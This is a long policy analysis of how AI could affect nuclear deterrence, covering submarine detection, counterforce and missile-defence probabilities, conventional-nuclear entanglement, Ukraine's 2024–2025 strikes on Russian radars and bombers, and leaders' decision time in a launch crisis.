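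Estimates of what such networks could achieve vary widely. Asia Times cites a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

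The risk to submarines depends as much on geography as on technology. A dense sensor network in the Taiwan Strait or South China Sea would endanger the American attack submarines that might defend Taiwan, but American missile submarines do not need to go there because their weapons have a range of thousands of kilometres.

Being at sea does not protect every submarine. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, long before modern AI, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. A state with noisy submarines, or with only one or two at sea, has much more to fear from better sonar than one with a quiet fleet. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of three submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 73 percent chance of destroying all three and a 27 percent chance of leaving at least one with its missiles.

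### Why destroying almost everything may not be enough

The same multiplication makes a larger force of launchers harder to destroy completely. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all n is sⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 20 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |
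| 99 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |

If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, an attack on 100 launchers would leave five on average. To be 90 percent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would have to fail against only about one launcher in 1,000, a success rate that nothing in the Iranian campaigns comes near.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and this can help either side. One event sometimes exposes many launchers at once, such as a spy handing over the dispersal plan or a hacker reading the orders sent over the crews' network. Suppose the attacker has such an advantage four times in five and then destroys each launcher with 99.9 percent probability. Otherwise, the probability is 75 percent. The average for each launcher is still about 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6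 percent to 72 percent. In the remaining fifth of cases, about 25 launchers survive, and the attacker might not find out that it lacked the advantage until their missiles started arriving.

Dependence between the outcomes of individual strikes can also protect the defender. The first explosion alerts crews not yet under attack, who can then scatter, hide or fire. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, and the alarm then cuts its chance against another ten to 80 percent each, the chance of destroying all 20 falls from 36 percent to 6 percent. A successful strike therefore has to be nearly simultaneous, which is hard to plan when launchers and submarines are thousands of kilometres apart. AI could help time the strikes and reassign weapons when a target moves.

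If an attacker uses one AI recognition model to look for all the launchers, its attempts to destroy them are more likely to succeed or fail together. A single flaw in the model, or one type of camouflage that defeats it, could save every launcher. The attacker would have good reason to worry about this, because it could never test the model against the real force under wartime conditions.

### Missile defence and the survivors

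Missile defence affects the decision to attack because it could stop the few weapons the attack had missed. Defences that a full arsenal would overwhelm might still stop five missiles.

Pimpale puts the current American defence against intercontinental missiles at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If four interceptors aim at the same warhead, all four miss about 4 percent of the time. In the attack on 100 launchers, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each, an average of five survive. If every missile carries one warhead, 20 interceptors are enough to aim four at each of those five. With this defence, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 0.6 percent to about 81 percent.

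This is far too optimistic for a real war. Five surviving missiles with three warheads each would require 60 interceptors, and decoys would use up more. Interceptors that share a design fault would also miss together. But the targeted state's planners cannot assume that everything will go wrong for the attacker, so they may fear even a modest missile defense.

The Golden Dome programme increases that fear. President Trump announced it in 2025 as a shield for the whole United States, with some interceptors in space. China has called it evidence that Washington wants "absolute security". CSIS modelled an American nuclear strike on China's mobile missiles in the 2030s and found that even a much larger Chinese force on high alert might keep at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. An attack with that many warheads would be within the "limited" range that supporters of better defences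 want to stop. CSIS also warns the United States against trying to exploit this advantage, partly because the strike would use up too many of the warheads that Washington needs to deter Russia.

AI could improve missile defence by distinguishing warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors to targets. Pimpale suggests that it could also cut costs enough for thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. This is a forecast about manufacturing, and it envisions far more interceptors than the 44 ground-based ones the United States has deployed.

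Some missile defences would make a crisis more stable. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that could protect American missile silos but not cities. These would help American weapons survive a first strike without reducing the damage an opponent could do in retaliation.

### How far the "new era of counterforce" goes

Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal. They argue that each cut gives an attacker fewer targets, while the conventional weapons and sensors that can threaten those targets keep improving. They also think restraint would achieve little, because the United States will build better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes a growing ability to attack other states' nuclear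 forces, even mobile ones.

Their opponents start from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *The End of MAD* (2025), recalls the older theory that major nuclear rivals would end up in this condition. The usual reasoning is that another launcher, tunnel or decoy costs less than a reliable way to find and destroy it, so a rich state can rebuild its deterrent faster than a rival can wear it down.

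The two sides partly agree, because Lieber and Press accept that the most powerful states should still be able to deploy forces that survive, though they expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. The evidence supports Lieber and Press on silos, and probably on small forces with poor air defences. It does not yet support them on large mobile forces or quiet submarines, where Sanchez's findings and the Iranian launcher counts favour Glaser's side.

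Optimists and pessimists still disagree about how many weapons have to survive. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. The China teams in the Taiwan war games reasoned this way when they dismissed American nuclear superiority. Pessimists reply that a leader who already expects a nuclear attack may accept the loss of one city to avoid losing twenty. The first-use condition allows for both views, because optimists assume that A is high for a leader under almost any conditions, while pessimists assume that the leader compares A with B.

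Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote a more recent *Foreign Affairs* article on whether much stronger AI could end MAD. They discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. AI might help a state destroy its rival's weapons, disable the rival's NC3 or stop the surviving missiles. They treat it as a separate question whether any of this would bring geopolitical dominance.

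Partial success in each of these routes can add up, so analysts are wrong to dismiss them one at a time, as they often do. In the missile defence example, the attack almost always left surviving weapons and a single interceptor missed almost half the time, yet combining the two gave the attacker a high chance of escaping retaliation.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. The lead would have to be so large that the other side could not adapt in time. Software can improve within months, but satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors take years to build in the necessary numbers. Rivals would see much of the construction and could respond with cheaper measures, such as keeping more launchers out of garrison.

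### Using AI to hide

Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception at least as much as detection. A recognition model depends on learned features, such as an outline, a heat pattern or a typical convoy. A defender can train its own model, search for whatever fools it and build decoys that exploit it. AI can also generate false radio traffic and plan convoys that appear to carry missiles.

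Decoys work by making the attacker waste weapons. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. An attacker that aimed 300 weapons at 300 of these targets would hit about 30 launchers and leave about 70. Without the decoys, it could aim three weapons at every launcher. The decoys have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, because an inflatable lorry that looks right in a photograph may give the wrong radar echo.

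AI could protect real launchers as well. Satellite orbits are predictable, so software can schedule movements for the gaps between passes and choose routes with many tunnels and trees. Staff can run recognition software on images of their own bases to see which features reveal them. Fetter and Sankaran add that large constellations of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders, which would make nuclear command harder to cut off.

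A program that plans every launcher's movements also creates a new weakness, because it has to store or calculate all their hiding places. SIPRI warns that an opponent may be able to extract sensitive data from military AI models and use it to locate key assets. One theft could expose the whole force at once, as in the example where the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rose to 72 percent. Giving each unit its own plan, with some random choices that headquarters does not know, would limit the damage but make the units harder to command.

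### When leaders believe a force is vulnerable

States can fear a disarming strike even from a rival that cannot carry one out. In Glaser's account of the older theory, the most likely cause of all-out nuclear war was the fear of being attacked first. Schelling illustrated this fear with an armed homeowner and an armed burglar, each of whom might shoot because he expects the other to. Between nuclear states, that fear depends on estimates of secret systems, and neither side can test its estimates.

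AI makes those estimates harder. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. If the hunter's leaders believe a salesman's or general's exaggerated account of a new tracking system, they may think A has fallen from 90 to 30 when the retaliation would be as devastating as before. In the first table of examples, that fall cut the threshold for striking first from 90 to 30 percent. The hunted state's leaders can make the same mistake about the same system, which would raise their q.

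Horowitz also describes "trust gaps", in which a system works better than people believe. A state that underrates its opponent's tracking may leave its launchers exposed and tempt an attack it could have prevented. Correct beliefs would be safest if both states' nuclear forces could survive an attack. If one state's forces could not, publicly demonstrating this might be the worst outcome, because it would give both sides a reason to strike early.

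A state that fears for its nuclear forces can protect them in several ways, some of which alarm its opponent. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that the Iran war will encourage North Korea to build more launchers, decoys and small bunkers. These are expensive but fairly stabilizing, because they reduce the need to decide quickly. North Korea may also be tempted to send its launchers into the field earlier in a crisis, or whenever American forces build up nearby. That would make them harder to destroy, but the United States or South Korea might see it as escalation. Satellite images of launchers leaving a garrison look much the same whether the crews have orders to hide or to prepare to fire.

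## Attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

An attacker can weaken a nuclear arsenal without searching for its weapons. Many satellites, radars, radio links and air bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a commander who only wants to win a conventional war has good reason to attack them. In the first-use condition, losing such a system can raise both C and q.

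### From a conventional strike to a nuclear crisis

James Acton has developed this argument in the most detail. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, describes what he calls an "incidental attack". During a conventional war, one side destroys a radar or satellite because the other's defences depend on it. That system also warned of nuclear attack or carried nuclear orders, so its loss weakens the victim's nuclear deterrent, whatever the attacker intended. The victim can't be sure of that intent. It sees only that it has lost part of its nuclear command system, and a nuclear attack might begin in the same way.

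The victim's response depends on what it fears. China and Russia already worry that the United States could disarm them, so they might take the strike as the start of an attempt to do so. The United States has less reason to fear being disarmed, but it could mistake an attack on its warning systems for preparation for a limited nuclear strike. It also relies on satellites and radars to find enemy missiles and guide interceptors, which would limit the damage from a nuclear war. If China began destroying these systems during a conventional war, Washington might think it had to act at once or lose the ability to limit that damage.

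Acton thinks the attacked state is more likely to make nuclear threats or take steps to protect its remaining forces than to use nuclear weapons immediately. But its opponent may misread those steps too.

There are examples in each domain. In space, the American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also alert defences against conventional missiles. If those defences were stopping Russian conventional missiles fired at Europe, Moscow might attack the satellites to get more missiles through. Washington could conclude that Russia was preparing nuclear strikes on the United States.

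A state that finds foreign code in its command network may be unable to tell whether the code is meant to collect intelligence or to shut the network down. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, write that China seems especially worried about such operations. Russian experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought that the systems for commanding strategic nuclear forces were probably isolated enough to be safe from hackers, but considered the radio links to warning satellites more vulnerable.

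In the air, the danger comes from bombers that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. In a crisis, Russia might send up nuclear-armed bombers so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. American forces might then shoot one down, believing it was on its way to launch conventional missiles.

China's land-based DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An American strike meant to stop conventional missile attacks could therefore destroy a nuclear weapon.

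New conventional weapons are likely to increase the number of shared systems. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders, which most ground radars would barely detect. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States used conventional gliders against Russia, it would therefore have a reason to attack Russia's early-warning satellites, which might previously have played no part in a conventional war.

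### What a victim can infer from a strike

The formula for false alarms also applies to a destroyed radar. Let p be the victim's estimate, before the strike, that a nuclear attack is coming. Let a be the chance that an enemy preparing a nuclear attack would destroy this radar, and b the chance that an enemy fighting only a conventional war would do so. Then:

P(nuclear attack coming | strike) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

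Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 1 percent and a is 90 percent.

| What the enemy has destroyed | b | Probability that a nuclear attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| A radar that also supports air defence | 30% | about 3% |
| A radar used only for nuclear warning | 1% | about 48% |
| Five shared systems, if the victim treats each strike as separate evidence | 30% each | about 71% |
| Five shared systems, if one conventional plan required all five strikes | 30% for the whole set | about 3% |

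A strike on a shared radar is weak evidence of a coming nuclear attack, because the enemy also had a conventional military reason to hit it. It would be much more alarming if the radar served only nuclear forces, but on these figures such a strike is 30 times less likely in a conventional war.

The last two rows help explain Talmadge's concern that Chinese leaders might tolerate any single loss but not several together. A leader who multiplies the evidence from five strikes as if they were independent may become convinced of a nuclear attack, even though a single plan to destroy air defences explains them all.

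Acton's simplest remedy is to make officers and officials aware that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose. This awareness raises the value of b they assume in the formula. However, Acton and his co-authors say that few people in China or Russia see inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this lack of concern makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the possibility in peacetime will be more inclined to assume the worst in a war.

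### The case against the theory

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that the theory depends on a false dilemma, in which a leader must either use nuclear weapons or lose them. A leader under attack can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move missiles into tunnels. Firing first at a state that can still retaliate would invite the attack the leader fears.

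They also doubt that a leader would have time to fire. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h and detected 100 km away arrives in six minutes. In that time the victim would have to identify the bomber, contact the national leadership, decide and launch.

Kroenig and Massa's argument is strong when A is high, because a rise in C then hardly changes the threshold for a disarming strike. It is weaker when applied to limited nuclear use. They say that a state with a vulnerable arsenal would gain little by firing one or two weapons, because the United States could respond by destroying the rest. But they accept that a state like Russia, whose forces could survive such a strike, can credibly threaten limited nuclear war.

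Kroenig and Massa's list of better options also includes putting bombers on alert, moving mobile missiles and making veiled nuclear threats. Acton expects much the same responses, and the two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous they are. Acton thinks the United States could mistake them for preparations to attack. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts might make a nuclear accident more likely and say this may deserve further study.

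Kroenig and Massa also cite three past conflicts that did not escalate as the theory predicts. Soviet fighters fought American nuclear-capable bombers over Korea, and India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. But as they acknowledge, nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other, and in no past case could weapons that serve both conventional and nuclear forces plausibly have disarmed the other side.

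### How AI makes these attacks more likely

Targeting software may favour systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces because more units depend on them. For example, a program might score each enemy radio relay by the number of units that would lose contact without it. A relay serving ten air-defence batteries would score 10, while one serving the same ten batteries and three nuclear missile brigades would score 13 and rank higher. The program would count the nuclear brigades like any other units unless someone had programmed it to treat them differently.

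China's plan to use AI to find weak points in the network connecting American forces could have the same effect. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), describes the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which carry orders to American nuclear forces over links that are hard to jam. The armed forces have used these satellites mainly for conventional messages, so software that measured their traffic would probably identify them as an important conventional target.

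Having more targets to review also gives staff less time to notice a problem with each one. Suppose one proposed target in 100 is a shared system and reviewers recognise nine out of ten of these. At 100 targets a day, they would miss one shared system every ten days. At 1,000 a day, roughly the American pace on the first day of the Iran war, they would miss one every day. They would miss more if faster reviews were also less careful.

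The error could also come from the records. An old entry might list a radar as part of the air defences and omit its role in nuclear warning, much as an old entry listed the Minab school as a military site. Even a careful officer could then approve the strike, seeing no reason to question it.

AI may have one calming effect. If everyone knows that conventional campaigns now routinely hit shared systems, each strike is weaker evidence of nuclear intentions. But the victim still loses the radar, and the calming effect depends on its leaders believing that a program's scoring rule explains the attack.

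### The links between CJADC2 and NC3

Attackers will also have more targets as more systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The American CJADC2 programme is meant for conventional operations, but Hays considers its tools for detecting threats and sharing data to be directly relevant to nuclear command. In future designs, AI would combine data from warning radars, missile-defence radars and ships, and decide which sensor should track each missile. An early-warning radar would then share a network with a destroyer defending a conventional fleet.

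In 2024 Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the US Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, explained why the service wants closer links between its nuclear and conventional command systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command* reports that the two were completely separate when he was a lieutenant. The Air Force could then put an expensive satellite into a high orbit without worrying about it, because nobody could reach it. Others can now threaten satellites, so Gebara wants the alternative message routes that the conventional network offers. Pentagon budget documents say that the two systems "must be developed in synchronization".

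Gebara expected much less automation in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than in conventional command. That limits software's role in nuclear decisions, but an enemy could still attack a satellite that both networks use. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System was not yet formally part of nuclear operations when Hays wrote, so the two networks are still some way from merging.

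Commercial equipment makes the boundary between conventional and nuclear systems harder to draw. The Air Force planned to spend about $68 million on research into using commercially based technology for NC3. Commercial networks are already wartime targets. Wan writes that a cyberattack hit the satellite company Viasat as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, probably to disrupt the Ukrainian military's communications. A similar attack on a company that also carried American nuclear messages would affect the United States' ability to command its nuclear weapons.

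The Pentagon certifies systems for nuclear use to ensure they work as intended even under attack. New groups of small satellites may supply useful warning data without this certification. Hays asks how officers should weigh that data alongside a signal from a certified satellite, a question that gets harder if an AI system has already combined the two.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

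Ukraine attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites in May 2024. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that a drone attack on 22 May damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. A second attack targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images of the Orsk site showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. Both sites are used to detect ballistic missiles approaching from the south.

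A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces. This explanation is partly plausible for the Armavir radar. Acton calculated in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) that it could cover a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and could probably detect some of the ballistic missiles that the United States had given Ukraine. Those missiles were already getting through, however, so destroying the radar offered Ukraine little benefit. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

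Acton thought that the attacks had only slightly weakened Russia's warning system, because other sensors could partly make up for the damage. He worried more that Russia would expect further attacks, since Ukraine had shown that it considered such radars legitimate targets, and that Moscow might believe Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Russia's nuclear policy already allowed nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considered a nuclear response unlikely but thought Russia might put its nuclear forces on higher alert as a warning.

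The attacks worried Washington enough that it complained to Ukraine. Liang reports that Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" on 3 June, although Acton wrote on 6 June that Moscow had said nothing about the attacks. Ryabkov also accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent them. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated that the Americans might have directed the operation.

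### Operation Spider Web

A year later Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, 117 drones attacked four airfields at the same time and destroyed 41 aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* also gives a total of more than 40 aircraft but reports only that the drones struck them. The total includes A-50 radar planes as well as bombers.

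Wan's lower estimate of 10 to 13 disabled nuclear-capable bombers measures the nuclear effect more directly, but it is also uncertain because it comes from an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru.

AI seems to have helped the drones hit aircraft that people had chosen. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine trained the AI on old Russian planes in museums so that the drones would strike the aircraft's weak spots. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists have used for years, kept the drones on course. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that operators worked with the AI and that drones switched to autonomous flight when they lost their signal.

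The operation is therefore good evidence that cheap, partly autonomous weapons can reach shared systems deep inside a nuclear power's territory. It provides little evidence about whether targeting software would choose such systems, because Ukrainian planners had already chosen the targets.

Their purpose was also ambiguous. Kyiv had an ordinary military reason to destroy bombers that were attacking Ukraine, but the Security Service of Ukraine boasts that it destroyed part of Russia's "nuclear triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. A Russian planner could cite that statement as proof that Ukraine meant to weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent.

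### What Russia's restraint proves

The first-use condition may explain why neither operation led to nuclear use. Russia still had missiles on land and at sea, so the damage raised C only slightly. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks could be the start of a nuclear strike only if another state was behind them, and Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States about Spider Web in advance. Using nuclear weapons would have had serious consequences for Russia, which kept A high.

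In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wan suggests that Spider Web could have been far more dangerous if Russia had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

Russia's restraint is evidence against the idea that any attack on a nuclear-related system leads quickly to nuclear war. It also shows that declared policy is a poor guide to what a state will do, since Russia had widened its stated conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, before Spider Web. But two cases cannot rule out a serious risk. If each operation had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been an 81 percent chance that neither led to it.

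Acton worries most about a war between the United States and China. China would face a nuclear-armed attacker that might hit dozens of its shared systems within days, so it would have much more reason to suspect a disarming attack than Russia had in 2024 or 2025.

### Using AI to protect nuclear sites

The software that proposes a shared system as a target could also warn against attacking it. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues expect leaders to limit intrusive surveillance in a nuclear crisis, including by requiring high-level approval for some operations. Armed forces could set similar limits on targeting.

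A screening program would compare each proposed strike with a map of known nuclear-related sites. It would also check what lies within the expected blast area and which forces depend on the target. If it found a possible nuclear link, it would block the strike until a senior commander had reviewed the evidence. That commander should be outside the team that proposed the strike, because the team has an interest in getting the strike approved.

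Such a program could save a lot of time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are shared systems, and that the program flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the rest. The commander would have about 58 targets to examine, and the tenth shared system would go unexamined. At ten minutes per target, the review would take just under ten hours, compared with nearly 167 hours for all 1,000.

The program would need several kinds of data. Images taken over many years could show the fences, bunkers and special vehicles typical of nuclear storage sites. Intercepted signals could reveal which units use a command post. The program could calculate a radar's coverage from the direction and height of its antenna and the curve of the Earth. Acton's analysis of Armavir and Orsk used this kind of geometry, and the program could repeat it for every radar on a target list.

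Secrecy limits the information available to the program. China and Russia have disclosed little about which of their command systems serve both missions, and a buried cable may leave no visible sign of what it carries. Images cannot show whether a DF-26 has a nuclear or conventional warhead, because the warhead is inside the missile. The program could flag every DF-26, but commanders in a war over Taiwan might soon tire of asking permission to attack one of China's main conventional weapons.

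The attacker's own secrecy can be just as big an obstacle. Intelligence about nuclear sites may be held in a restricted database that the conventional targeting system cannot search. Connecting the two would help the screening program but would also give more people and machines access to a list of the enemy's nuclear sites. That list could also guide a deliberate counterforce attack, so an enemy that discovered it might not believe it was meant to keep those sites from being hit.

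A defender that learns nuclear sites are off limits may also exploit the restraint by placing conventional launchers beside them or making an ordinary base look nuclear. The attacker must then accept more losses or drop the rule. Screening will probably work best for large, fixed systems such as warning radars, because they are hard to fake and outsiders can establish their purpose in peacetime.

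### Shared or separate networks

Engineers could also reduce the danger by giving nuclear forces their own satellites, radars and radio links. An enemy would then have less reason to attack those systems in a conventional war, and a weakness in a conventional network would be less likely to affect nuclear command.

Sharing systems can make communications more resilient, since a message that can travel through many military and commercial networks may get through after an enemy has destroyed the dedicated route. This lowers the pressure on leaders to act before they lose contact with their forces. Sharing also costs less. Acton and his co-authors expect the cost of separation to be a significant barrier for Russia. Kroenig and Massa add that a ban on weapons with both roles would require the United States to convert or hold back most of its bombers, fighters and cruise missiles.

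Leaders may also get better information from a shared network. If a warning satellite reports a launch, ships and regional radars could help show whether the missile is heading for a nearby air base or the capital. But officers would still need to see each source separately.

Shared systems may deter attacks, because an enemy who fears nuclear escalation may spare a shared command post. China may value this protection for its conventional missiles. Kroenig and Massa also note that more nuclear-capable launchers give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. This deterrence fails if the attacker does not know that a system is shared, or if the attacker's software does not account for it.

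Complete separation of conventional and nuclear systems is unlikely. Hersman and her co-authors think the two kinds of mission already depend on each other too much for separation to be the main way to reduce risk. Acton doesn't think any design is perfect either. Dedicated systems cost more, while large numbers of simpler satellites have other problems. With the invented figures above, an attack on a dedicated system would also be far more alarming than one on a shared system.

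A sensible compromise would be to share most of the network but keep a few dedicated links for the most important orders. The United States has something close to this in its E-6B aircraft, which can trail long wire antennas to reach submarines and can send launch commands to land-based missiles if ground command centres fail. These links reduce the harm from losing a shared satellite, which eases the pressure to respond at once. But they may not stay safe. Acton warned in 2019 that long-range hypersonic interceptors could eventually threaten command aircraft, which he then considered the least vulnerable means of communication.

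## Speed, decision time and delegated authority

An attack on a shared satellite is most dangerous when the victim's leader believes there is no time to find out what the attacker intended. AI can lengthen or shorten the time available, and so can the rules that armed forces adopt because they fear reacting too slowly.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Launch on warning leaves very little time to decide, because the leader has to order retaliation before the incoming missiles land. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described what would follow a Russian missile launch against the United States in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

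| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles (minutes 10 to 15) |
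| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses a response and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president has less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best after officers have established that the attack is real. Blair's figures are compatible with Lewis's estimate. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to act on evidence from two kinds of sensor.

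The people involved can also fail. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes do not join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019) after Congress asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time. They consider a massive attack on American nuclear forces the least likely reason for a president to need a quick decision. They think a president is more likely to face the decision after an enemy has already used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and would then have hours or days to make it. The thirty-minute timeline therefore describes a rare case, though a mistake in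 that case would do the most harm.

### How AI could add minutes, and how they could disappear

The president's share is whatever remains of the flight time after the other steps:

time to deliberate = flight time − time to brief the president − time to carry out the order

On Blair's figures, this is 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes. Suppose software helps officers assess the attack and connect advisers faster, saving four of the first ten minutes. The four minutes and the changes in the table below are invented.

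| Situation | Flight time | Briefing | Carrying out the order | Left to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| AI saves four minutes | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| AI saves four minutes, but the enemy's missiles arrive four minutes sooner | 23 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| AI saves four minutes, but staff use them to prepare more options | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| AI saves four minutes, but a submarine fires from close by | 15 | 6 | 10 | none |

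In the last row, even an instant decision would come too late to get all the land-based missiles out of their silos.

Faster detection would save little time. Satellites already detect a launch within about a minute, and Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would gain only "seconds or minutes". The larger delays come from assessing the data and assembling people. Horowitz thinks faster recognition of a launch could still give a leader time to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgement.

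But software cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. In the second row, the president would get the briefing at minute 6 and still wait until minute 10 to 15 for radar data. The four extra minutes would help to bring in advisers and explain the options, but the president would have only satellite evidence during that time. A president who used the early briefing to decide early would know less than one who followed Blair's timeline.

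Whether leaders get the benefit therefore depends on procedure. Shanahan quotes General Cotton telling the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Speeding up decisions is a different goal from giving leaders longer to deliberate, although the same software could serve both. Shanahan judges that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

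Opponents can also cancel the gain from faster processing by using weapons that are hard to detect, since an undetected weapon gives the system no data to process. Chambers and colleagues found American warning sensors poorly placed to track cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring gliders. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast to reach their targets undetected.

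### Whether the leader has to decide before impact

All these calculations apply only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. Americans have argued for decades about whether to launch on warning. The physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Ronald Reagan, attacked it in the Washington Post (National Security Archive, 2019). Launch on warning strengthens deterrence because an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos, but it also means that a false alarm can start a nuclear war.

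Blair's timeline gives a president good reason to wait. American submarines would begin firing only at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads had exploded. A president who waited might lose most of the land-based missiles but could still use the submarines if the order could reach them. Chambers and colleagues recommend making nuclear forces and their command system harder to destroy, which reduces the need for a quick decision whatever the flight time. But they advise keeping the option of prompt launch because they think it helps deter Russia from attempting a disarming strike.

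Waiting can also correct a mistaken belief. In the earlier warning example, a second sensor that detected nothing cut the leader's estimate from 91 to 9 percent. If that sensor is a radar that reports at minute 15, a leader who decides at minute 10 acts on the 91 percent estimate.

### "When Speed Kills"

In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz argued that leaders may give up the chance to wait because they fear losing a conventional war too quickly. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he applied this argument to autonomous weapons and asked how they would affect arms races and the stability of deterrence.

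Armed forces want AI so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond, which Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, called operating at "machine speed". But Horowitz points out in NTI's *Risky Business* that a country fighting at that speed can lose a war faster as well as win one faster. Leaders may fear that they will be beaten, or killed, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against this, they may put their forces on higher alert, adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegate, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leaders are dead or out of contact.

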